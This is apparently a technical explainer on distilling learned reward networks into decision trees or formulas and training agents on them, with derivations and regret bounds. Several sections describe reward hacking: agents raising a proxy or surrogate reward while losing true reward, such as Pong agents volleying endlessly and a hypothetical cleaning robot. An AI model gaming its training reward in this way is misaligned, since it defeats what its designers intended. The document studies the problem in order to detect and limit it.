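# Training agents on distilled surrogates of a learned reward

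## The gold reward, the reward network and its surrogate

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. For many tasks nobody can write a good reward function by hand, so researchers often train a neural network to predict which behaviour people prefer and use its output as the reward. Such a reward network can work well, but nobody can tell from its weights which behaviour gets a high reward.

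Distillation, which fits a simple model to the outputs of a complex one, is one way around this. Here the simple model is a small decision tree or a short formula, which serves as a surrogate for the reward network. A decision tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to each situation, such as whether a pole leans by more than five degrees, until it reaches a leaf, an end node that assigns the same reward to every situation that reaches it.

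Besides reading the surrogate, researchers can train a fresh agent on it instead of on the reward network. A person can then check the agent's objective line by line, but the surrogate only approximates the network, which itself only approximates what people want. Distillation might smooth away errors that an agent would have exploited, or it might add new ones. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of agents trained on a distilled surrogate and agents trained on the original network. Most of the evidence comes from the nearest case that anyone has tested, directly learned reward trees, which are not surrogates because researchers fit them to preference labels with no network in between.

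### Return and occupancy

At each time step, the agent is in a state. For a cart balancing a pole, the state is the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The agent takes an action (push left or push right) and the environment moves to the next state. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which gives each action a probability in every state.

The return is the total reward that a policy earns, with later rewards counting for less. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formula for it. Written out step by step, for a policy $\pi$ that is paid by a reward function $R$, it is

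$$J(\pi, R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[(1-\gamma)\left(R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\right)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how fast later rewards lose weight. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ only rescales the sum, so that a policy earning a reward of 1 at every step has a return of exactly 1.

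Occupancy, written $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. It gives a second way to write the same return:

$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

A mistake in the reward function changes a policy's return only in proportion to the time the policy spends in the states where the reward is wrong. Even a large error has no effect on the return if the policy never enters those states. But training changes the policy, and therefore how much time it spends in each state.

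### Learning a reward from comparisons

The standard recipe for a reward network comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a network $\hat r$ to the answers with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns summed rewards into a probability of preference:

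$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips. If their summed rewards are equal, the model gives each clip a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the network's predictions and the human labels, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible. In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the task's real reward.

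The formula depends only on the difference in total reward between clips, so adding a constant to the reward of every step doesn't change the predictions for clips of equal length. The zero point of a reward network is therefore arbitrary, and the size of its returns is not directly comparable with that of returns under any other reward. The labels also provide no information about states that no clip contained.

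### Reward hacking

The gold reward is the reward that defines success. In control experiments it is the environment's own reward function, which researchers hide from the agent during training and then use to score the finished policy. The name comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which studied language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a time and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word overoptimization for the phase after the gold score peaks, where more proxy reward strictly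 means less true reward.

Reward hacking is gaining on the training reward while losing, or failing to gain, on the gold reward. Gains and losses are measured against a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulator. They first require that the training reward correlate with the gold reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, because otherwise any bad reward function, even the gold reward with its sign flipped, would count as "hacked". Hacking has then occurred if the optimised policy gets less gold reward than the base policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) keeps this definition. Also counting a failure to gain makes the definition slightly broader, so that it covers cases like one from Christiano and colleagues, who tried collecting all their comparisons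 at the start of training. The resulting agents in the video game Pong sometimes avoided losing points without scoring any, in endless volleys. The network had learned only part of the reward from the early clips, and training moved the agent's occupancy to where the missing part mattered.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a much stricter definition, under which a pair of reward functions is hackable if any two policies exist that the functions rank in opposite orders. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant or they rank every policy identically. By this standard, practically every surrogate and reward network is hackable. Unhackability is also not transitive. A surrogate could be unhackable with respect to the network, and the network with respect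 to the gold reward, without the surrogate being unhackable with respect to the gold reward. The useful question is whether training in practice finds policies that are ranked in opposite orders, and how much gold return is lost when it does.

### One policy, three returns

A policy trained on a surrogate has one occupancy and three returns, under the surrogate ($R_S$), the reward network ($R_N$) and the gold reward ($R_G$). Training increases the surrogate return. Changes in the other two returns show whether a problem comes from the surrogate's fit to the reward network or from the reward network itself.

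This example extends one from Skalse and colleagues. A robot cleans a house, and the gold reward is 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. Suppose its battery lasts long enough to clean either the kitchen alone (gold return 3) or the attic and bedroom together (gold return 2.5). The network and surrogate rewards below are invented, and each surrogate is a tree too small to give every room its own leaf.

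| Network pays (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Surrogate pays | Training on the surrogate moves the robot | Surrogate return | Network return | Gold return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1.83, 1.83, 1.83 | from kitchen to attic and bedroom | 1.83 → 3.67 | 3 → 2.5 | 3 → 2.5 | The robot hacked the surrogate |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.25, 1.25, 2 | from kitchen to attic and bedroom | 2 → 2.5 | 2 → 2.5 | 3 → 2.5 | The robot hacked the network, through the surrogate |
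| 1, 2.5, 3 | 1.3, 1.3, 3 | from attic and bedroom to kitchen | 2.6 → 3 | 3.5 → 3 | 2.5 → 3 | The surrogate removed an error of the network |

When the robot hacks the surrogate, the network return falls along with the gold return, because the network valued the rooms correctly and the tree averaged their values in a single leaf. When it hacks the network, the surrogate and network returns rise together and only the gold return falls, because the tree has copied the network's undervaluing of the kitchen. In the remaining case, the network overvalues the bedroom, and the tree reduces the error by putting the bedroom in one leaf with the attic. This reduction depends on the distillation data, the states and actions on which the surrogate is fitted. The leaf's value of 1.3 assumes four attic cleanings for every bedroom cleaning. With the proportions reversed, the leaf's value would be 2.2, the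 attic and bedroom together would earn 4.4, and the surrogate would increase the network's error.

The gold return is available only in experiments. The network return is also available in practice, since anyone who distilled a network still has it and can use it to score the new agent's behaviour without more human labels. A rising surrogate return with a falling network return is a warning that the two rewards disagree about the new behaviour. It does not show which reward is right, and the table includes one case where the network is right and one where the surrogate is. The comparison also misses errors that the surrogate inherited from the network, because both rewards share them.

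The same accounting works as an equation, once all three rewards are on a common scale:

$$J(\pi,R_S) - J(\pi,R_G) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,[R_S - R_N] + \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,[R_N - R_G]$$

The left side is how much the surrogate overstates the policy's success. On the right, one sum collects the surrogate's errors in copying the network, and the other collects the network's own errors. Both sums weight each error by the trained policy's occupancy. Fidelity error, the usual measure of a surrogate's quality, is the average gap between surrogate and network on the distillation data, so it weights the copying errors by the distribution of that data instead.

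### A surrogate to read and a surrogate to train on

People may want a surrogate for two different purposes, one of which is to explain the reward network. The agent still trains on the network itself, as it does with other explanation tools. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) computes which parts of an input most affect the reward and feeds in hand-made inputs to test hypotheses. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) shows a stretch of behaviour next to an altered version, with the reward for each. If such an explanation is wrong, a person ends up with a wrong belief about the network, but the agent's training doesn't change.

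The surrogate can also serve as the training objective. This is attractive because the agent then optimises exactly what the person reads. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022), which learns trees directly from preferences, points out that a learned reward is at once a model of what people prefer, a standard for the agent's behaviour and the causal link between them. The drawback is that every error in the surrogate becomes part of what the agent is trained to pursue.

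Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, also learn their trees directly from preferences, but they come closest to proposing that agents be trained on a distilled tree. As future work, they suggest distilling reward networks known to cause unintended behaviour into reward trees. Their stated purpose is to understand those networks, and they do not discuss training a new agent on the resulting trees.

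### Why distilling a reward differs from distilling a policy

Distillation is already common for policies, but its results there may not carry over to rewards. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) used a trained policy network to generate a large set of states and actions, then fitted a tree of up to 1,024 leaves to predict the action from the state. The tree scored 488 against the network's 500 on the cart-and-pole task, and 5,023 against 8,898 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. On one version of a lunar landing task, the tree outscored the network by 233 to 149, and they suggest that the network may have been overfitted. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) gives a less favorable account of the method, reporting that distilled trees often perform very differently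 from the original policies.

A distilled policy is not trained further after it is fitted to its teacher, so its errors matter only in the states it happens to reach. A wrong action can take it into states the teacher never visited, where it may make more mistakes, but nothing steers it towards those mistakes.

Training an agent on a distilled reward adds a second round of optimisation, which steers the agent towards states whose reward the surrogate overestimates. A single leaf that overestimates reward in a rarely sampled region can therefore shape the whole policy, even if it adds almost nothing to the fidelity error. Underestimates do less visible damage, since the agent avoids the affected states and loses whatever reward it could have earned there. Reward surrogates also take more computation to check. Ringer and Tokic could re-run their tree after each round of pruning and undo cuts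 that reduced return too much, whereas the same check on a reward surrogate takes a full training run each time.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran the closest existing protocol, without the distillation step. They froze a learned reward network, trained a new agent on it from scratch and scored that agent on the gold reward. In HalfCheetah, giving the original agent more training between rounds of comparisons improved that agent but made the new ones worse. They suspect that the comparisons had come to show mostly good behaviour, so the network gave poor guidance to an untrained agent. A frozen network can therefore fail a new agent even without distillation. A fair test of a surrogate would compare an agent trained on it with a new agent trained on the frozen network, not with the original agent, which had the advantage of training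 alongside the network.

### Two expectations

Simplification may act as a regularizer, keeping a model from fitting the quirks of its data. A tree with twenty leaves has little room for isolated spikes of reward, which an agent would exploit. Bewley and colleagues prune their trees partly for this reason. They cite a finding by Tien and colleagues that larger reward models run a higher risk of causal confusion, in which the learned reward function rewards something that merely accompanied success in the data.

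Simplification might instead create exploits. Skalse and colleagues compare a smooth, bell-shaped reward with a step function that looks like a harmless simplification of it. The two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, one that stays put and one that moves to either of two other states with equal chance. A tree's reward is also a step function. Gao and colleagues' results are not clear evidence for this side. Their smaller proxies, trained on a bigger model's judgements, reached lower gold scores than their larger ones, but the bigger model was the gold reward by construction, so a small proxy had nothing to gain by departing from it. A real reward network makes errors, so departing from it can help or hurt, depending on whether the copying discards mostly the network's mistakes or mostly what it learned about the task.

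## How a reward network is distilled and used for training

The information lost in distillation depends on which transitions researchers collect, which network outputs they record for them, how they fit the surrogate and how they use it to train the agent. No standard method seems to cover all of these steps for rewards. The details below come from related work on distilled policies, distilled learning algorithms and directly learned reward trees, and some may need adjusting for reward surrogates.

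### Collecting transitions

A transition is a state, the action the agent took there and the state that followed. The easiest source of transitions is the agent that trained alongside the reward network, since its episodes are already on disk. But a competent cart-and-pole agent rarely lets the pole fall, so its episodes contain few samples of the reward the network assigns to falling. A new agent that starts from scratch will spend most of its early training in states where the pole is falling.

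This matters less when researchers distil a policy, because the tree will replace the agent that produced the data. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fitted its trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, then checked on 20,000 held-out pairs how often the tree and the network chose the same action. A similar held-out test for a reward surrogate would hardly cover the falls.

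To evaluate their learned rewards, Bewley and colleagues generated 200 trajectories per task with a planning agent whose effort they varied at random between episodes, so some trajectories were close to optimal and some barely better than random. The same method, with the reward network as the planner's objective, could produce a broader mix of distillation data. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, distilled learned components of training algorithms, such as optimisers, by querying them on synthetic inputs instead of data from an environment, because samples from actual training runs can be heavily skewed. For a reward network, many synthetic states may be physically impossible, and a small tree that uses leaves on them has fewer left for states that an agent can reach.

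### What to ask the network

The obvious question is what the network pays for each transition. The surrogate then minimises the average squared gap over the $n$ recorded transitions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(R_S(s_k,a_k) - R_N(s_k,a_k)\right)^2$$

A looser target is the network's total reward for each trajectory, which the surrogate can divide among the steps in any way. An even looser target is the network's preference order, which only requires the surrogate to rank pairs of trajectories as the network does. The looser targets discard information, but they let a small tree use its few leaves for differences that change which behaviour ranks higher. They don't guarantee a good policy, though. On two of their three aircraft tasks, Bewley and colleagues' best trees predicted the direction of preferences more accurately than neural networks did, but agents trained on the networks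 did better.

When distilling a policy, researchers can optimise more directly for return. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) grew policy trees to maximise cumulative reward instead of classification accuracy, and reported gains in performance and consistency with the original policy. A reward surrogate has no equally direct criterion, because measuring the return it leads to requires training an agent on it each time.

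The network's outputs also need a common scale, because their zero point and unit are arbitrary. Bewley and colleagues divided their networks' outputs by the standard deviation over the recorded data, then shifted them so that either the lowest or the highest reward was zero. The shift doesn't affect which policy is best in tasks of fixed length, but it does when episodes can end early, because the agent gains by prolonging an episode if every reward is positive and by ending it if every reward is negative. Bewley and colleagues chose negative rewards for a landing task, in which an episode's end usually meant success.

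### Fitting a regression tree

The standard algorithm for regression trees is CART (classification and regression trees). It starts with all the samples in one leaf, whose reward is their average. It then tries every feature and every candidate threshold, and keeps the cut that most reduces the total squared error around the leaf averages. For a leaf that a cut divides into a left group of $n_L$ samples with average reward $\bar r_L$ and a right group of $n_R$ samples with average $\bar r_R$, the reduction is

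$$\frac{n_L\, n_R}{n_L+n_R}\left(\bar r_L - \bar r_R\right)^2$$

A good cut therefore separates groups that are both large and far apart in reward. The algorithm repeats the search across all leaves until the tree reaches a size limit, and never revises an earlier cut.

Suppose the data contain six states in which the pole leans by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 degrees, and the reward network assigns them rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. A tree with a single leaf predicts 0.5 for every state, with a total squared error of 1.00. A cut at 5 degrees gives two leaves with values of 0.9 and 0.1 and reduces the error to 0.04. A second cut reduces it only to 0.025.

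Pruning removes such late cuts if they don't reduce the error enough. It works backwards through the tree, merging leaves, and picks the version with the lowest error plus a penalty $\alpha$ for each leaf. With $\alpha = 0.02$, the two-leaf tree scores 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the three-leaf tree 0.025 + 0.06 = 0.085, so pruning returns the two-leaf tree. If the network's outputs were ten times larger, every squared error would be a hundred times larger, and the same $\alpha$ would keep all six leaves. Dividing the outputs by their standard deviation first removes this dependence on scale.

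The mix of transitions also affects which cuts the tree makes. In Bewley and colleagues' Chase task, one aircraft pursues another, and the gold reward subtracts 100 points whenever the pursuer drops below an altitude of 50. If a reward network has learned this penalty exactly and a fraction $p$ of the samples lies below the threshold, cutting there reduces the average squared error by $p(1-p) \times 100^2$. That is 99 when 1% of the samples lie below it and about 10 when 0.1% do. The best single cut on a reward term that varies evenly over a range of 10 points reduces the error by 6.25. When only one sample in 10,000 lies below the threshold, the altitude cut reduces it by only about 1, and a tree with a tight size limit may never make that cut. Recording more low-altitude flight, or giving those samples more weight, would restore the cut.

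Choosing one cut at a time can also miss rewards that depend on two features together. For example, a network might output 1 when the pole rotates back towards upright and 0 when it rotates away. A cut on only the direction of lean, or only the direction of rotation, leaves the average reward at 0.5 on both sides, so neither cut alone reduces the error, although the two together would eliminate it. Growing a large tree and pruning it afterwards makes this failure less likely than stopping as soon as no single cut helps.

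Readability sets a separate limit on tree size. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* had about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20. Trees that large may suit an automated checker, but they are too long for a person to read as a statement of an agent's objective. Policy trees sometimes stop growing before they reach their size limit. For the MountainCar task, Ringer and Tokic never got more than 340 leaves, even with a limit of 2,048. But a reward network outputs a real number that differs slightly from state to state, so another split can nearly always lower a reward tree's error a little. The size of a reward tree therefore depends more on the size limit and penalty.

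### Soft trees

A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a probability. Kalra and Brown compute the probability of going left at node $i$ for an input $x$ as

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\right)$$

where the weights $w_i$ and the offset $b_i$ are learned, $\beta$ sets how sharp the decision is, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the bracketed sum $x \cdot w_i + b_i$ is 0.1, the input goes left with a probability of 52% when $\beta = 1$ and 99% when $\beta = 50$. The chance $P^\ell(x)$ of reaching leaf $\ell$ is the product of the branch probabilities along its path, and the reward is the weighted sum over leaves:

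$$R_S(x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\, r_\ell$$

Each leaf's value $r_\ell$ is also learned, either as a probability-weighted average over a fixed list of rewards or as a blend of a minimum and a maximum that the user chooses. The tree's output changes smoothly with its weights, so gradient descent can adjust the whole tree at once and revise early splits later in training. To distil a network, one would replace Kalra and Brown's preference loss with the squared difference between the tree's output and the network's.

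This makes the tree harder to read. Each node's test now combines all the input features or, in Kalra and Brown's version for images, passes them through a small convolutional layer, and every leaf contributes to every reward. They therefore harden the tree after training, so that each input receives only the reward of its most probable leaf.

Hardening a soft tree, so that it returns only the reward of its most probable leaf, can change the reward a lot. Suppose the root of a depth-two tree sends an input left with a probability of 55%. The left node splits this evenly between two leaves with reward 1, so each has a probability of 27.5%. The right node sends 90% of its 45% to a leaf with reward 0, which gives that leaf a probability of 40.5%. If the last leaf also has reward 0, the soft tree returns 0.55, but the hardened tree returns 0 because the most probable leaf is on the right. Training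 never minimised the hardened tree's error, so anyone who plans to train an agent on it should measure fidelity again after hardening. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between smoothly varying rewards, which help the agent learn, and simpler ones that people can follow.

### Fitting a formula

Symbolic regression searches for a short formula instead. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a general-purpose open-source tool for this search. PySR represents each formula as a tree of operators, variables and constants, and by default evolves 40 separate populations of 1,000 formulas at once.

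At each step, PySR draws 12 formulas at random from one population and usually picks the fittest. It then mutates a copy of that formula, for instance by changing a constant, replacing addition with multiplication, or inserting or deleting a term. Occasionally it swaps parts between two formulas. The new formula replaces the oldest in the population rather than the worst, which keeps the search from settling too early on one form. After many steps, it simplifies the formulas algebraically and tunes their constants with a conventional optimiser. The populations also occasionally exchange members.

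PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its tree, unless the user defines complexity differently. For example, $3.2 + x_1$ has three nodes. The search returns the most accurate formula it found at each complexity, which shows how error trades off against complexity. To keep both simple and complex formulas in the population, it penalises the complexities that have recently become most common.

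The gold reward of Bewley and colleagues' Follow task, in which the agent joins another aircraft in formation, shows what such a curve might look like:

$$r = -(\text{dist} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error})$$

Here dist is the distance to the other aircraft and up error is the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes. The whole formula has ten nodes. Dropping the closing-speed term reduces it to six but adds some error. A regression tree does badly on this reward because it has to approximate a slope with constant steps. Cutting the range of one feature into $k$ equal steps leaves an error proportional to $1/k$, so halving the error takes twice as many leaves, or four times as many if the reward slopes along two features. A tree can capture the altitude penalty in Chase exactly with one cut, while a formula built from smooth operators can only approximate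 it. However, PySR lets users add their own operators, including conditional ones.

Someone still has to choose a formula from the curve. PySR's default rule balances accuracy against length, but Goldie and colleagues found that the formula with the lowest error, whatever its length, consistently gave better results in reinforcement learning. They were distilling training algorithms, not rewards, but the same may well apply to a surrogate reward. They also found that formulas scaled poorly to learned algorithms with many inputs. Reward networks that take dozens of features or raw pixels may have the same problem, although PySR can select the most important features before it starts.

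### Equivalent rewards that are not equally easy to fit

Two reward functions can lead to exactly the same optimal policy while one needs three leaves and the other hundreds. The main reason is potential shaping, which adds to every transition the change in some function $\Phi$ of the state:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state. When the discounted rewards of an episode add up, each $\Phi$ term cancels against the one from the following step, and only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state, is left over. (In episodes that end, $\Phi$ must be zero at the end.) The policy has no influence on where it starts, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount.

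*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) uses a ten-by-ten grid in which only the top-right square gives a reward of 1. A decision tree can fit this reward with two tests, one for the column and one for the row. Suppose the reward is then shaped with a potential $\Phi$ equal to the negative of the walking distance to the goal. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, shaping adds $0.9 + 0.1d$ to a step towards the goal from distance $d$, which is 2.7 at the far corner and shrinks as the agent gets closer. It adds $0.1d - 0.9$ to a step away. The shaped reward therefore depends on the direction of movement and changes from one diagonal of the grid to the next, while a tree that tests one coordinate at a time can split only along rows and columns. If $\Phi$ is instead a random number for each square, almost every transition needs its own leaf. Neither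 form of shaping changes the best route to the goal.

A reward network may contain any amount of such shaping, because its preference labels constrain $\Phi$ only partly and people may themselves reward progress as well as success. A surrogate fitted to per-step rewards has to copy the shaping along with the task. Fidelity error is then misleading, since a tree that captured the task perfectly but omitted the shaping would score badly.

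Jenner and Gleave simplify the reward before interpreting it. They represent $\Phi$ as a small neural network and train it by gradient descent to make the shaped reward either sparse (mostly close to zero) or smooth (changing little from one step to the next). The method needs only the reward network's outputs, and the shaping leaves the ordering of policies unchanged. They contrast this with fitting a simple global model to a reward, which usually produces a reward that is not equivalent to the original. Russell and Santos fitted such a model in 2019 to study feature importance.

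When three kinds of shaping were added to hand-made grid rewards, the method recovered something close to the originals. It did less well on learned rewards. A grid reward learned from preference comparisons still looked very noisy after preprocessing, and one learned from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. In a task where a car has to climb out of a valley, the preprocessed versions of the learned rewards were much easier to follow but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the network. If so, preprocessing would help distillation in two ways, by making the surrogate smaller and by separating errors from harmless shaping.

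Their goal was to visualise rewards, though, and they warn that shaping can make a reward easier or harder to optimise even when the best policy stays the same. For example, an agent trained on the sparse grid reward gets no signal until it happens to reach the goal. *EvIL* (2024) deals with a related problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations. The standard loss doesn't distinguish between rewards that differ only in shaping, so the recovered reward can be poor for training a new agent. To avoid this problem with a surrogate, one could fit the tree to the simplified reward, then add a shaping term back during training. People would read the tree, and the shaping term could be an unreadable network without changing which policies are optimal.

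### Trees learned directly from preferences

Learning a reward tree directly differs from distillation. Bewley and Lecue (2022) introduced the method in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, and Bewley and colleagues refined it. The method builds the tree in four stages from a set of trajectories and preference labels between some pairs of them.

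1. They give each trajectory $i$ a single score $g^i$ that makes the observed preferences as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. They spread each score evenly over the trajectory's $T^i$ steps, and set a leaf's reward to the average over all the steps that fall in it.
3. They grow the tree by adding one cut at a time. The original method uses the CART criterion, applied to the evenly spread scores. The refined version instead picks the cut that most reduces the share of preferences whose direction the tree gets wrong.
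4. They prune the tree back, choosing the size with the lowest preference error plus a penalty per leaf.

With $n_{il}$ for the number of steps that trajectory $i$ spends in leaf $l$, the leaf's reward is

$$r_l = \frac{\sum_i n_{il}\; g^i/T^i}{\sum_i n_{il}}$$

Suppose one trajectory of 20 steps has a score of 20 and another has a score of 0. The better one spends 15 steps in leaf A and 5 in leaf B, and the worse one does the reverse. Leaf A then gets a reward of 0.75 per step and leaf B gets 0.25, which gives the trajectories returns of 12.5 and 7.5. The trajectories are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 5 because the method does not identify which steps produced the score.

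A surrogate can be fitted to a separate reward for each step, so it doesn't have to guess how a trajectory's return divides among its steps. In Bewley and colleagues' Chase task, the tree had only 1,000 comparisons among 200 trajectories of 20 steps to learn from. A reward network trained on those comparisons could supply a reward for each of the 4,000 steps and for any further transitions that were recorded. One leaf of their best Chase tree shows the problem with spreading a trajectory's return evenly over its steps. The leaf contained a single step, from one of the best trajectories, so it gave a high reward for being far from the target aircraft. A network that had seen many similar steps in worse trajectories would probably have valued that state lower, and a surrogate would have copied the lower value.

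The surrogate also copies the network's errors about which steps mattered. Results for directly learned trees could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well surrogates work, depending on how good the network is. Distillation and direct tree learning become nearly identical if the network ranks pairs of trajectories and the four stages then build a tree from its rankings, but this loses most of what distillation adds.

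### Putting the surrogate into training

In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent learns from experience without predicting what its actions will do. Replacing the reward with the surrogate takes one change to the code. After each step, the program evaluates the surrogate on the transition and passes the result to the learning algorithm. The reward then affects the policy gradually, through many updates to the agent's estimates of future return.

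Planning agents use the reward more directly. Bewley and colleagues used PETS, an agent that learns a model of how the environment responds to actions. Before each action, it simulates 20 sequences of 10 actions, scores each by the total reward from the tree, shifts its search towards the best five and repeats this ten times. It carries out only the first action of its plan, then plans again. Each decision therefore takes at least 2,000 reward evaluations, which a small tree can compute quickly. A new surrogate takes effect at the next decision because the agent has no old value estimates to unlearn.

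This could greatly reduce the computing needed to compare candidate surrogates. On the Follow task, soft actor-critic, a model-free agent, needed around 50,000 episodes and about nine hours of computing to match what PETS achieved in 200 episodes and an hour or less. However, if every sequence the planner imagines stays inside one leaf of a hard tree, they all score the same and the planner cannot choose between them on reward, whereas a model-free agent can in principle learn about rewards that lie further ahead.

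Researchers can keep the surrogate frozen throughout training or refit it periodically. Every few hundred episodes, for example, they could record the agent's latest transitions, query the reward network on them, add them to the distillation data and fit the surrogate again. Refitting takes no new human labels, but someone has to read the surrogate again each time, and the agent's target changes during training. For agents such as soft actor-critic, which learn from stored past transitions, the program must also recompute the stored rewards after each refit.

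Bewley and Lecue updated their directly learned trees by growing and pruning the existing tree whenever new labels arrived. Bewley and colleagues found that this kept poor early splits in place, so they regrew the tree from scratch at each update. The new trees' rules still tended to stabilize as labels accumulated. Freezing a tree too early can hurt the agent, since some of Bewley and Lecue's agents gradually lost gold reward once their trees stopped changing.

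Refitting a surrogate to a frozen network is a weaker remedy than those agents needed, however. Their trees received new human judgements of the agents' latest behaviour, while a refitted surrogate receives only the old network's reward predictions. Refitting can correct the surrogate's copying errors in states the agent has begun to visit, but correcting the network's own errors there requires new human labels, further training of the network, and another round of distillation.

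## How surrogate error turns into policy loss

Suppose a surrogate never differs from the reward network by more than $e$, in any state and for any action. Let $\pi_S$ be the policy with the highest surrogate return, which is what training on the surrogate aims for, and $\pi_N$ the policy with the highest network return. Return is an average of rewards weighted by occupancy, so switching from one reward function to the other changes the return of any single policy by at most $e$. This gives a chain of inequalities:

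$$J(\pi_N,R_N)\;\le\; J(\pi_N,R_S)+e \;\le\; J(\pi_S,R_S)+e \;\le\; J(\pi_S,R_N)+2e$$

The outer steps switch reward functions, and each adds an error of at most $e$. The middle step holds because no policy has a higher surrogate return than $\pi_S$. The agent's regret under the network, which is how far its return falls below the best policy's, is therefore at most $2e$.

The bound of $2e$ applies when returns are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1. Many papers drop the scaling factor $(1-\gamma)$ and add up the discounted rewards, which turns the bound into $2e/(1-\gamma)$. With $e = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent loses at most 10, out of a maximum return of 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. Reward error enters in the same form in recent work such as *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains agents on a learned model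 of their environment.

The loss can reach 10. If the network's reward is 0.55 for staying in one place and 0.45 for staying in another, a surrogate that assigns 0.50 to both is never off by more than 0.05. An agent trained on it gains nothing by choosing the better place, and if it picks the worse one it loses 0.1 at every step. But the bound is often much larger than the actual loss. A surrogate that adds 5 to every reward has $e = 5$ and a bound of 1,000, yet in a task that never ends early the agent behaves exactly as it would under the network's reward.

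Small trees also rarely have a small $e$, because the worst-fitted state across all leaves determines $e$. CART can fit rare states badly, as with low altitudes in the Chase task.

### From the largest error to the average error

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the distillation data with state $s$ and action $a$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute gap between surrogate and network on that data. A policy $\pi$ visits states in different proportions, so the gap it experiences is weighted by $\mu_\pi$ instead of $d$. Dividing and multiplying by $d$ relates the two:

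$$\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi\,|R_S-R_N| \;=\; \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi}{d}\;d\,|R_S-R_N| \;\le\; K_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad K_\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{d(s,a)}$$

The factor $K_\pi$ is the largest ratio of the policy's occupancy to the data's share. Repeating the chain of inequalities with $K_\pi\,\varepsilon$ in place of $e$ bounds the regret by $(K_{\pi_N}+K_{\pi_S})\,\varepsilon$. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proves a version with a single $K$ for both policies, which gives a bound of $2K\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the unscaled returns. That $K$ must bound the ratio at every time step, not just on average over time, so it can be larger.

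If the policy visits states in the same proportions as the data, $K_\pi$ is 1 and the fidelity error equals the average gap the policy encounters. If the policy spends all its time in a state that makes up 1% of the data, $K_\pi$ is 100. An average gap of 0.01 on the data could then consist of a gap of 1 in that state and no gap anywhere else, in which case the policy would encounter a gap of 1 at every step.

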